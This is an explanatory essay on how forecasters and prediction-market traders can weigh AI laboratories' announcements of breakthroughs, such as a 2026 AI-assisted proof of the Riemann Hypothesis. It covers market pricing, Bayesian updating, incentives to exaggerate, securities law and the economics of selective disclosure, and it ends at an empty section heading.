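# How forecasters and prediction markets should treat AI laboratories' announcements of breakthroughs

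## Forecasts, market prices and what an announcement can change

AI laboratories, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, announce their results in papers, blog posts, launch events and their staff's social-media posts. Forecasters put numerical probabilities on future events, and traders in prediction markets bet on them. Both groups often learn of an advance from the laboratory that claims it, before outsiders can check it. The laboratory gains investors, customers and recruits if people believe the claim. Forecasters who believe every announcement will sometimes make large revisions without good reason, but if they discount every announcement they will sometimes miss a real advance.

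On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI laboratory Anthropic, wrote in a four-page note on his own website that he believed he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Anthropic's AI model Claude. The hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the pattern of the prime numbers, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Alpöge also released 17 million lines of code for checking the proof. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the expected date for a proof on Metaculus, a site that pools people's forecasts, was 2035 just before the news and had been in the 2040s as recently as July. Forecasters there had to decide, without reading all the code, whether to change their forecasts.

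This claim held up. A day later, the maintainers of the proof-checking language Lean and its library Mathlib certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). An earlier claim proved false. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive posted that the company's GPT-5 model had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but it had found solutions already in print. Forecasters have to choose a probability before they know whether a claim will hold up.

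### What a market price means

A prediction-market contract pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. If the event has a 40% chance, the contract is worth 40 cents on average, an example from the American exchange Kalshi's *Working with Event Contracts*. Traders who think the chance is higher than the price implies have a reason to buy, and those who think it is lower have a reason to sell or to bet on the other side, as the computer scientist Tim Roughgarden explains in *CS269I*, his Stanford lecture notes. Their trades push the price towards some blend of their beliefs. The essay *Prediction Market FAQ* argues that a reader who cannot tell which expert to trust should trust the market instead, because if one expert were reliably better than the price, somebody could make money by betting on that expert's word.

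The percentage Polymarket displays is the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices, or the last traded price if the gap is wider than 10 cents. In early November 2026, its page for *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*, where traders could bet on Anthropic's value at its stock-market listing, showed 66% for the bracket from $1.50 to $1.75 trillion. Buying "Yes" cost 68.3 cents and buying "No" cost 37.3 cents. Because one Yes and one No together always pay exactly $1, buying No at 37.3 cents is the same bet as selling Yes at 62.7 cents. The midpoint of 62.7 and 68.3 is 65.5, which rounds to 66%. A trader whose own probability lay between 62.7% and 68.3% had no reason to accept either price. Only about $68,000 had gone into that bracket.

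A prediction market's price can differ from its traders' average belief about an outcome's probability, although Polymarket tells its users that the price "directly represents the market's belief" in that probability. *Makers or Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) reviews the theory. Charles Manski showed in 2006 that if traders care only about their average winnings and put all their wealth on the side they prefer, a price of p is compatible with an average belief anywhere between p² and 2p − p². At 20 cents, that range is 4% to 36%. Later authors found that price and average belief are equal under particular assumptions about how much people bet and how their beliefs are distributed.

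The useful test of market prices is how often events at a given price happen. Bürgi and colleagues examined 46,282 Kalshi contracts from 2021 to April 2025 and found that prices were fairly accurate, and more so as a market neared its close. They also found a favourite–longshot bias, meaning that contracts on unlikely events cost too much and those on likely events slightly too little. People who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money. This bias matters for AI because contracts on dramatic breakthroughs usually start as longshots. But the study's prices come from the last ten days of each market, and AI contracts may run for years.

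Errors in market prices also vary by subject. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), an analysis of 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket, found that political prices were persistently too close to 50%, while short-horizon weather prices were too far from it. A price of 62 cents can therefore stand for different probabilities depending on what the contract is about and how long it has left to run. A good record on elections or rainfall doesn't justify reading an AI contract's price to the nearest percentage point.

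### Where the forecasts come from

Four platforms supply most of the numbers in what follows. Kalshi and Polymarket take real-money bets. Kalshi obtained a licence from the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission in November 2020, while Polymarket grew offshore and has been moving into the American market. Both depend largely on subjects other than AI. Sport made up 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume and 37% of Polymarket's when *Mantic Monday*, a column on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compared them in early 2026. The columnist suspected that the questions people most want answered, such as whether building ever larger models will lead to human-level AI, get too little attention because they take years to resolve or are hard to settle. AI companies' finances do attract bets. *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported that the two exchanges'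 markets on Anthropic's listing had drawn tens of millions of dollars by late October.

Manifold is a prediction market that runs on mana, a play currency that can't be converted to cash. The site offered a cash sweepstakes for a time but dropped it in February 2025, according to Ahmed's *Manifold Predictions Review*. People try to forecast well there mostly for the sake of their reputation; *Play Money And Reputation Systems*, another Astral Codex Ten essay, calls play money a reputation system in disguise. Anyone can open a market on any question, so Manifold often has one on an AI claim when the exchanges have none.

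Metaculus users enter a probability or a date instead of buying and selling, so the site is not a market, as the company stresses in *Less Noise, More Truth*. The site combines the entries and scores each user once the answer is known.

| Platform | What users put up | Source of the displayed number | Who decides the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | Real money | Midpoint of best buying and selling prices | Holders of a cryptocurrency, UMA, by vote |
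| Kalshi | Real money | Last traded price | Kalshi staff |
| Manifold | Play money | Current price, after trades with other users or an automated market maker | The user who created the market; moderators can overrule |
| Metaculus | No stake | Median of users' forecasts, with more weight on recent ones | Metaculus administrators |

These designs react to news differently. On an exchange, one trader with enough money can move a thinly traded price within minutes, whether that trader is well informed or merely excited. On Metaculus, one person barely shifts the median, which changes much only as people return and revise their forecasts. Mowshowitz notes that many users had not updated their Riemann forecasts in a while, so forecasters probably actually expected a date somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026.

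### Turning an announcement into a number

The standard method for changing a probability in the light of evidence is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 20% means one chance in favour for every four against, or odds of 1 to 4. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% probability (the prior) to the hypothesis that an AI system has solved a certain open problem. A laboratory then announces that its system has done so. The forecaster estimates that such an announcement would appear 60% of the time if the advance were real and 20% of the time if it were not (the false-alarm rate). Dividing 60 by 20 gives a likelihood ratio of 3. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 4 by 3 gives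 odds of 3 to 4, or a probability of about 43% (the posterior).

If a laboratory is 60% likely to make the same claim whether the answer to the forecast question is yes or no, the likelihood ratio is 1 and a 20% forecast stays at 20%, however impressive the announcement sounds.

Applied in reverse, the rule shows how much weight traders put on a piece of news. In the week of the Riemann proof, the real-money price on somebody settling another great problem, P versus NP, before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%, according to a post by the writer Patrick McKenzie that Mowshowitz quotes. P versus NP asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. Moving from odds of 1 to 19 to even odds takes a likelihood ratio of 19. Mowshowitz calls the jump an overreaction, but he also thinks 5% was too low. Had the price started at 15%, a ratio of just under 6 would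 have raised it to 50%, so a large jump may partly correct a bad prior.

Forecasters can measure what such a move puts at risk with the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time. For the forecaster who went from 20% to 43%:

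| | Penalty at 20% | Penalty at 43% |
|---|---|---|
| The event fails | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| The event happens | 0.64 | 0.33 |

The move worsens the score by 0.14 if the claim comes to nothing and improves it by 0.31 if the claim is good. It therefore improves the expected score whenever the true chance is above about 31%, halfway between the two forecasts. A likelihood ratio of about 1.8 raises a prior of 20% to that level. A forecaster who used a ratio of 3 when the right one was 2 would therefore still have a better expected score than one who did not move, but if the right ratio was 1.5, the forecaster who did not move would have the better expected score.

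A trader faces similar stakes. Buying Yes at 20 cents risks 20 cents to win 80, so if the true probability is 43%, the purchase earns 23 cents on average before fees. If the announcement carried no information and the true probability is still 20%, the trader loses only the fee on average.

### Four kinds of announcement

The likelihood ratio depends heavily on what the laboratory is claiming, because some claims are much easier for outsiders to check than others.

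Benchmark scores are results on a fixed set of test problems. They are less exact than they look because they depend on the harness, the software that sets a model's tools, memory and number of attempts during a test. Discoveries are new results about the world or about mathematics, such as a proof, an enzyme or a drug candidate. Outsiders can check these in principle, though it may take a day for a proof in Lean and years for a drug. Measures of internal progress are figures about the laboratory's own work, such as the share of its code that its models write. The laboratory holds the records and usually chooses the definition. Dated predictions are forecasts by a laboratory or its chief executive that a system will be able to do something by a certain year. Anyone can judge whether they were right, but only after the date has passed.

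A single document can contain both a discovery and a prediction, as Alpöge's note did. Others could check the discovery at once, but its certificate does not verify his expectation that a stronger result, the Extended Riemann Hypothesis, would follow with more time.

### Two opposed rules

People who follow AI tend to fall back on one of two habits when an announcement arrives.

One option is to ignore what companies say about themselves. A careful sceptic can grant that every sentence in an announcement is true and still object that the laboratory chose which sentences to include. It runs many experiments, publishes the flattering results when it suits, and would have had something good to show this month whether or not the event in question had come any closer. On that view the likelihood ratio is near 1, and an outsider cannot work out how near without knowing what the laboratory left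 out. Waiting also causes little delay when outsiders can check a claim quickly; with the Riemann proof, it took one day. And if forecasters are known to raise their estimates after announcements, a company that wants a higher forecast, say in the weeks before it sells shares, can easily get one by making an announcement.

The other habit is to assume that insiders know most. A laboratory's staff use its systems before the public does and see the failed runs as well as the successes, while outsiders extrapolate from older products. Alpöge reached his result late on 15 November and messaged Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to ask whether he could announce it so close to the company's stock-market debut, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He published on the 20th, the day after the shares began trading,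 according to the Hindustan Times's *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. For those five days, a few people knew of a proof that the public forecast put nine years away. *Mantic Monday* applies the same idea to betting, arguing that insider trading hurts the other traders but makes the price more accurate for everyone who only wants to read it.

Defenders of this second rule can admit that companies boast. A forecaster can adjust for boasting because its direction is known, but can't replace information that only the laboratory has. Mowshowitz reports a forecast in which Claude put the chance of a Riemann proof within a 40-day window at 0.05% and dismissed anything above 0.5% as badly miscalibrated. According to the review that followed, the biggest mistake was failing to consider why anyone was asking, because the question itself hinted that the proof might already exist.

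## Why laboratories publicise results and what restrains them

How often a laboratory raises a false alarm depends on what its people gain from a bold claim and what they lose if it is wrong. If they profit from being believed and face no penalty for errors, false alarms will be common, and any single announcement will have a low likelihood ratio. But laboratories also have reasons to play down what they can do, and the law restricts some kinds of claim much more than others.

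### Who gains from a bold claim

Laboratories spend heavily on computing long before sales cover the cost, so they depend on investors' expectations. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including 11 who worked or had worked at leading AI companies. They asked whether companies would release AI systems that could do AI research. Financial pressure came up in ten interviews and was the most common reason for expecting a release. One participant, a start-up founder, said that laboratories need to raise another $20 billion every year, which means managing investors' expectations and showing revenue growth.

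A stock-market listing gives a laboratory's owners more to gain or lose from its announcements. If Anthropic were worth $1.5 trillion, the low end of the range that Polymarket's traders thought most likely, news that raised its share price by 1% would add $15 billion to the value of shareholders' holdings, including those of employees who own shares.

Some evidence suggests that companies time exaggerated AI claims to help them sell shares. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (Wen and Guo, 2026) reviews research on AI-washing, the practice of exaggerating or inventing a company's AI capabilities. It cites a finding by Anand and colleagues (2025) that inflated AI claims cluster just before companies issue shares. It also cites an estimate by Li (2025) that in about 10.8% of company-quarters at US public companies, talk about AI exceeded investment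 in it by more than a set margin. That figure is of little use for judging AI laboratories, because most public companies are not AI laboratories, and Anthropic and OpenAI clearly do invest in AI. The finding about timing is more relevant, since laboratories also want a high price when they sell shares.

Announcements also help to attract customers and recruits, who have to choose a laboratory before they can see its unreleased work. Recruits may be easier to mislead than investors, because a well-paid job at a famous laboratory is worth having even if the promised breakthrough never comes. *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware*, a theoretical study of product announcements, describes how an established company might falsely announce a product to discourage a competitor from developing the same thing. A laboratory that claims a long lead may hope to discourage its rivals in this way, though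 the claim could just as easily spur them on. A company that seems close to a historic advance also has a stronger case when it asks a government for electricity supplies or for export controls that hamper its foreign rivals.

Employees have their own reasons to announce quickly. Scientists get credit for being first, and a social-media post reaches the public within minutes, while an internal review takes longer and may block the announcement. The claim about GPT-5 and the ten Erdős problems came from an executive's post, not a reviewed paper. Field and colleagues' interviewees mentioned a culture of boasting about capabilities and expected insiders to leak milestones.

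### Reasons to hold back

Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear view, half expected companies to keep research-capable systems to themselves, and only a fifth expected a public release. Participants in 12 interviews raised the concern that a company selling access to such a system would speed up its rivals' research. Participants in ten mentioned the shortage of computing power. One thought that $100,000 of computing might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries, in which case a company would be foolish to use that computing to serve customers. Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part, and they were predicting, so these counts show which reasons researchers find plausible, not how companies decide.

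A company can keep a model private and still boast about it. Technical details, such as how the company trained the model and which attempts failed, help competitors most, but outsiders need many of the same details to check the claim. A laboratory guarding these details can therefore announce a result boldly while publishing too little for anyone to verify it.

Laboratories can also have reasons to understate a capability. Several have safety policies that require tighter security or limits on access once a model reaches a certain level of dangerous capability. If test results fall near such a threshold, the company saves time and money by judging that the model has not crossed it. Fear of regulation can also give a company reason to describe its internal systems modestly. One scientist at a leading company told Field and colleagues that if a laboratory kept a research-capable system to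 itself, "the US government would intervene and the FBI would raid them".

It isn't always obvious whether these pressures make a claim more or less credible. In spring 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it described as unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software, but did not release it to the public. Anthropic's annualised revenue had just grown from $9 billion to $30 billion in about three months, so holding back its best model probably cost it sales. One argument was that this made the claim credible, because a company would be unlikely to invent a danger that stopped it from selling its product. Critics replied that the model might not have been ready, and that an alarming claim about it was good publicity before a stock market listing.

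In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks in 72% of attempts, against 1% for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. But the test used a stand-in for Firefox that lacked some important defences, and nearly all the successes relied on the same two flaws, which developers have since fixed. When Anthropic removed those two, the rate of full success fell to 4.4%. Anthropic published both figures, but commentators who repeated only the 72% made the model sound far more capable than the full results did.

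The Riemann proof is a clearer case of a company with reason to say less than its people knew. Anthropic first sold shares to the public during the five days when only a few people knew of the proof. If it had announced the proof then and someone had later found a mistake, investors who bought shares because of the news might have sued. Forecasters who took the laboratory's silence that week as evidence that it had nothing to announce would have been wrong.

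### What the law covers

US securities law applies to private companies as well as listed ones whenever they sell shares. Rule 10b-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) forbids false statements about facts that would matter to a reasonable investor, in connection with buying or selling a security. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of Nate, a private shopping start-up. They alleged that he had raised more than $42 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases when contract workers were doing it by hand. A year earlier, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay the SEC a combined $400,000 over false claims about their use of AI.

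The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices what companies tell their customers. In 2025 it brought a case against Workado, which had advertised that its tool could detect AI-written text with 98% accuracy. According to the FTC, independent testing found that the tool was 53% accurate on general-purpose text.

Investigators could check these claims against fairly plain facts, such as who was completing the purchases. Claims about what an AI system can do are often vaguer. In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) describe "glosslighting", in which a speaker uses a familiar word in a narrow technical sense, the audience understands it in the everyday sense, and the speaker retreats to the technical definition if anyone objects. One of their examples is the paper by Wei and colleagues that introduced chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write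 out intermediate steps before it answers. The paper left open whether the model was reasoning, but its title stated that the technique "elicits reasoning". LaCroix and colleagues stress that speakers can benefit from this ambiguity without meaning to deceive anyone. This makes fraud hard to prove, because a plaintiff under Rule 10b-5 has to show at least recklessness.

In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue over a pure omission under the rule's ban on misleading statements. They have to show that the omission made something the company said misleading. A laboratory that reports one successful experiment and never mentions forty failures might be telling a half-truth if its wording implies that the success was typical. Otherwise, it might be within its rights.

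Companies face stricter rules when they go public. They must file a registration statement describing the business, and people who bought the shares can sue the company over a material falsehood in it without proving that anyone meant to deceive. The law also limits publicity that could increase demand for the shares before and during the sale, although a company may keep releasing the kind of routine factual information it already gives its customers. The Riemann proof was not routine, which may be why Alpöge asked Amodei before announcing it.

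After a laboratory lists its shares, the law shields its forecasts from many private lawsuits, provided they carry meaningful warnings and were not made in connection with the initial offering. Statements of fact do not get this protection, so a listed laboratory runs less legal risk by predicting human-level AI by a certain year than by misreporting a test result.

Forecasters can compare a company's legal filings with its publicity. Wen and Guo describe companies that keep their annual reports cautious while making stronger claims about AI in promotional videos and on social media. If a laboratory's executives describe a breakthrough on a podcast but the prospectus omits or heavily qualifies it, the prospectus is probably the better guide to what the company is willing to defend.

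A private laboratory that posts a research result on its blog has much more freedom. It doesn't have to file the post with a regulator or publish its failed runs. Unless it uses the claim to sell shares or advertise a product, neither the SEC nor the FTC has an obvious case against it. Somebody who believes the post and loses money on Polymarket has bought neither shares nor a product from the laboratory.

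### Fields where researchers can measure exaggeration

Outsiders can rarely compare a laboratory's announcement with its internal records. In a few other fields, researchers have compared public statements with documents that show what the speakers knew.

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, compared 462 press releases on health research, issued by twenty leading British universities in 2011, with the scientific papers behind them. They looked for advice and causal claims that went beyond the paper's, and for conclusions about people that did not appear in papers on animals or cells. They also checked whether each release had led to at least one story in the national press.

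| Kind of exaggeration | Releases containing it | News coverage of those releases | News coverage of the other releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 59% | 52% |
| Causal claims from correlations | 33% | 57% | 50% |
| Conclusions about people from animal or cell studies | 36% | 50% | 43% |

None of the differences in coverage was statistically significant, and Sumner and colleagues concluded that there was little evidence that exaggeration attracts more news. But all three differences were about seven percentage points in the same direction, and the margins of error allow for a gain of over 20 points, so the data can't rule out that exaggeration modestly increases coverage. They do show that people often exaggerate when they have no share sale in prospect, and perhaps when they gain little from it.

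When a press release overstated a causal claim, 81% of the news stories about it did too, compared with 18% when the release had not. Ten newspaper articles about a laboratory's announcement may therefore provide no more evidence than the announcement itself.

These rates don't transfer directly to AI laboratories. University press officers write about papers that have already passed peer review, so readers can check the press release against a fixed text. An AI laboratory often publishes its own technical report on the same day as its blog post, and the same people may have shaped both. Scrutiny may reduce exaggeration, though. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) reports a fall in such overstatements, although the timing alone doesn't prove that the research caused it.

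Drug companies are a closer match for AI laboratories because they have more money at stake. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides not to approve a drug, it sends the company a "complete response letter" explaining why. For a long time the FDA generally kept these letters confidential while an application was pending, so the public heard only the company's account. The trade magazine Managed Healthcare Executive (2015) reported that Peter Lurie, then an FDA official, and his colleagues compared 61 letters from August 2008 to June 2013 with the companies' press releases. According to the FDA, companies left out 85% of its concerns about safety and effectiveness. When the FDA had asked for a new clinical trial, companies did not disclose the request about 40% of the time.

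Lurie told Managed Healthcare Executive that the companies' statements were typically accurate but misled people by leaving things out. *Public Rarely Knows Why FDA Rejects New Drugs* (Rapaport, 2015) reports that publicly traded companies did somewhat better than private ones, as they were more likely to issue a press release and their releases matched the FDA's letters more closely. Disclosure law may be the reason, but listed drug companies also differ from private ones in other ways, including their size.

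Companies disclosed even less about "refuse-to-file" letters, which the FDA sends when it considers an application too deficient to review. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) found that applicants had disclosed 16 of 103 letters and 35 of the 644 reasons in them.

The drug studies are good reason to expect a laboratory's announcement to be accurate but incomplete. They don't show how often good news turns out to be false, because every company in them had just received bad news. The 85% measures how much companies leave out after a setback. Laboratories might leave out less because they usually announce successes, or they might leave out more because they know that no regulator holds a letter that could contradict them. The FDA has since made such omissions riskier for drug companies. In July 2025 it published more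 than 200 letters, all about drugs it had later approved (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort*). It later released letters about unapproved drugs, according to *FDA releases denial letters for unapproved drugs, a step toward transparency*, from CSPI, an advocacy group that Lurie now leads. AI laboratories have no comparable documents that outsiders can consult.

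Software companies sometimes announce products, known as "vaporware", long before they are ready, and some are never delivered. Bayus, Jain and Rao (2001) examined 123 major software products announced in advance between 1985 and 1995, and found that 47% were more than three months late. The figure excludes abandoned products and doesn't distinguish deliberate bluffs from ordinary optimism about schedules. It is a reason to add time to a laboratory's promised release date, but it has little bearing on a claim that a model has already proved a theorem.

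Breaking such a promise can be costly. Hendricks and Singhal (1997) studied 101 companies that missed a product deadline and found that their market value fell by an average of 5.25% when they announced the delay. Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm (2010), in *Vaporware*, used a model to show that concern for reputation can make an announcement partly informative about a product's quality, even when announcing costs nothing. Investors also seem to want more than a promise. Prasad Mishra and Bhabra (2001), in *Assessing the economic worth of new product pre‐announcement signals*, found that share prices rose after early announcements that contained evidence but did not respond to those a company could easily reverse.

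Reputation restrains a laboratory only if people notice its failures. Customers notice when a product is late, but if a laboratory claims that an internal system doubled its researchers' productivity and the effect later disappears, outsiders may never find out.

### Would executives say it anyway?

Some critics would give executives' claims about AI no weight. They argue that a chief executive whose laboratory needs investors to believe in human-level AI will say that it is close, whatever he or she believes. If so, the statement's likelihood ratio is 1.

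This argument is sound for the general optimism any chief executive in that position would express, but much weaker for claims that would be hard to make if they were false. An executive can say every year that human-level AI is near, but Alpöge could not have published code that passed Lean's checks without a valid proof.

Laboratories also do not always choose the most flattering statement available. Anthropic reportedly projected revenue of $34.5 billion for 2027, yet had reached an annualised $30 billion by spring 2026. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because an annualised figure extrapolates from a short recent period. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it published a test of long documents on which the new model did worse than its predecessor. It said it had kept the test in for scientific honesty, but argued that the test did not reflect how people use the model.

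Defenders of the executives also argue that continued investment is evidence for the claims, because large investors can ask to see accounts, customer contracts and demonstrations that the public never sees, and they lose money if they believe a false claim. But investors may not understand the technology well enough to ask the right questions. Nate's investors put in more than $42 million and, if the charges are true, failed to discover that people were doing the work. Investors may also doubt the claims and buy anyway, hoping to sell at a higher price before others start to doubt them.

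Even a well-informed investor may back a laboratory while thinking a breakthrough unlikely. If a stake will return 20 times its cost if the laboratory builds human-level AI and nothing otherwise, the investor breaks even with a 5% chance of success. That multiple is harder to get at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, since the company would have to become worth $30 trillion. An investor who hopes to triple the money on the same all-or-nothing terms needs a one-in-three chance to break even, so investing on those terms appears to reflect much more confidence.

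But a laboratory with tens of billions of dollars in revenue could remain valuable without building human-level AI, so buying its shares is not purely a bet on a breakthrough. Investment is better evidence that the business is growing than that its latest research claim is true, especially if investors have seen the company's accounts but not its failed experiments.

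## What selective reporting does to the evidence

A laboratory can mislead people without saying anything false, by reporting only some of its results. Drug companies did this when they described the FDA's letters accurately but left out most of the agency's concerns. *Filtered Evidence*, an entry on the reasoning forum LessWrong, defines the term as evidence that somebody selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis. Forecasters can still learn from such evidence, but they have to consider what the laboratory would have announced if its results had been different.

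### The clever arguer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and reasoning, describes the problem in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences. Someone hires a clever arguer to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The law forbids him to lie but lets him leave things out. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds than on boxes without them. With enough such facts to choose from, he can convince a buyer who takes each one at face value of almost anything.

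Yudkowsky's simpler example is a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both equally likely at the outset. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. The probability that the coin favours heads depends on how the speaker chose those flips:

| The speaker's rule | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the coin favours heads |
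|---|---|---|
| Pick three flips before looking, then report them | 8 | 89% |
| Look first, then report three heads if there are three | 1.4 | 59% |
| Report every head | 1/16 | 6% |

Under the last rule, the listener can infer that the other seven flips were tails. The speaker says the same true thing in all three cases, so a listener who considers only the words can't know which probability is right.

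### One announcement from many tests

Suppose a model passes a certain test 50% of the time if it contains a real advance and 5% of the time, by luck, if it doesn't. If the laboratory runs one test and announces a pass, the likelihood ratio is 50 divided by 5, or 10. But the laboratory might run k independent tests of this kind and make an announcement if the model passes any of them. The model fails all k tests with probability (1 − 0.5)^k if the advance is real and (1 − 0.05)^k if it isn't, so:

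likelihood ratio = [1 − (1 − 0.5)^k] / [1 − (1 − 0.05)^k]

| Tests run | Chance of an announcement if the advance is real | Chance if it is not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 10 |
| 2 | 75% | 10% | 7.7 |
| 5 | 97% | 23% | 4.3 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 40% | 2.5 |
| 20 | almost 100% | 64% | 1.6 |
| 50 | almost 100% | 92% | 1.1 |

A laboratory that runs 50 tests will nearly always pass at least one, even if it has made no advance, so its announcement of a pass is almost no evidence of an advance.

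The full count of passes would be far more informative. A laboratory whose model passed exactly one test out of ten could truthfully announce that pass, even though one pass in ten is about 32 times more likely without the advance than with it. Five passes in ten would be about 4,000 times more likely with the advance. A laboratory with a real advance would therefore usually gain by publishing the full count, so forecasters have some reason to be suspicious when a laboratory reports a pass without saying how many tests it ran.

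These figures assume that the tests are independent, but a model that does well on one mathematics test tends to do well on others. If ten tests always gave the same result as each other, running all ten would be no different from running one, and the likelihood ratio would stay at 10. Selective reporting therefore weakens an announcement less when the ten tests are similar than when they are unrelated.

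Forecasters rarely know how many tests a laboratory ran. If one test and twenty seem equally likely, the right method is to average the chances of an announcement in the two cases. This gives 75% if the advance is real and about 35% if it isn't, for a ratio of 2.2. Averaging the two ratios themselves, 10 and 1.6, would wrongly give about 6. The correct ratio is close to the lower one because laboratories that run twenty tests produce most of the false alarms.

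Selective reporting matters much less when luck is very unlikely to produce the result. If a model without the advance would pass a test only once in a million attempts, a laboratory could run a thousand such tests with only about a 0.1% chance of a false alarm. Forecasters could accept the Riemann proof without knowing how many attempts had failed before it, because Lean is very unlikely to certify an invalid proof. The number of failures matters more for predicting whether the same system will settle P versus NP, because it would help show how often the system succeeds.

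### The best of several scores

Selection also inflates benchmark scores. Every score contains some chance error, and the standard error is the typical size of that error. If a laboratory tests several equally good versions of a model and publishes the highest score, that score will tend to be one that luck raised.

If errors are independent and normally distributed, the best of two scores is on average about 0.6 standard errors too high, the best of ten about 1.5, and the best of a hundred about 2.5. Suppose ten versions would each get 60% right in the long run and the standard error is 3 points. The best will score about 64.6% on average, but it should fall back to about 60% on new questions.

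Some laboratories have tested many private variants of a model before choosing which to show. If the variants differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real. The inflation from picking the highest score also grows slowly with the number of variants, so it is a poor explanation for very large gains. In this example, choosing the best of a hundred equally good variants would add only about 7.5 points on average, and a model that scored 80% would almost certainly be better than the others.

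### What silence reveals

Outsiders can sometimes infer from a company's silence what it is hiding. The economists Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News*, both made this argument in 1981. Suppose a laboratory has a test score from 1 to 5, each score equally likely, and outsiders know that it has one. The laboratory can publish the score or stay silent, but it can't lie, and it wants outsiders to think as highly of its model as possible.

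1. If laboratories stayed silent whatever their scores, outsiders would assume the average, 3. A laboratory with a 4 or a 5 would do better to publish.
2. Outsiders would then realise that a silent laboratory had a 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2. A laboratory with a 3 would therefore publish too.
3. Silence would now mean a 1 or a 2, with an average of 1.5, so a laboratory with a 2 would publish.
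4. Only laboratories with a 1 would have no reason to publish, and outsiders would know what their silence meant.

Economists call this process unravelling. If it worked perfectly for AI, forecasters could treat every missing score as the worst possible score.

Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) that unravelling can stop early when outsiders don't know whether the company has anything to disclose. Suppose there is only a 50% chance that the laboratory has run the test. Laboratories with a 1 or a 2 can now stay silent and pass for laboratories with no score. Outsiders who reason correctly will expect a silent laboratory's model to be worth about 2.6, slightly less than the 3 they would have expected before they knew whether the laboratory would publish. A laboratory therefore does better to hide a 2 and publish a 3.

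Forecasters can therefore learn more from some omissions than from others. If a laboratory omits a benchmark that nearly every other laboratory reports, it probably ran the test and disliked the score. Outsiders can infer very little when a laboratory doesn't mention an internal experiment they have never heard of.

Publishing may also harm the laboratory. Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) considers companies whose disclosures help their competitors. Suppose publishing a score harms the laboratory as much as losing 1.2 points of outsiders' esteem. A laboratory with a 2 would then end up with the equivalent of 0.8 by publishing, which is worse than letting outsiders assume it has a 1. If the harm is great enough, laboratories will keep even good results to themselves. Both exceptions applied to the Riemann proof in the days before its release, because the public didn't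 know there was a proof to announce and Anthropic would have taken a legal risk by announcing it during the share sale.

### Claims that nobody can check

Unravelling relies on laboratories being unable to lie about their scores. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) deals with cheap talk, statements that speakers can make without expense or penalty and that listeners can't verify.

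Suppose an executive knows how close a system is to some goal on a scale from 0 to 100, and readers think every value is equally likely. He wants them to believe a number 10 points above the truth, but no higher, because a larger exaggeration would hurt him later. If readers believed the numbers he gave, he would add 10 to each, so they can't take his numbers at face value.

He can still tell readers roughly how high the value is. Suppose they understand "we are making steady progress" to mean a value below 30 and "we are close" to mean one above 30. They will assume an average of 15 after the modest claim and 65 after the bold one. If the true value is 30, he would like them to believe 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65, so he doesn't mind which claim he makes. Below 30 he prefers the modest claim and above 30 the bold one, so readers can trust his choice. But they can't learn anything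 more precise from him. If he wanted them to believe a number at least 25 points too high, they could learn nothing from what he said.

If the incentive to exaggerate is strong enough, this model supports the critics who give no weight to an executive's general optimism. It also suggests that forecasters should give more weight to the broad category an executive chooses than to an exact percentage or date.

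### Choosing the test in advance

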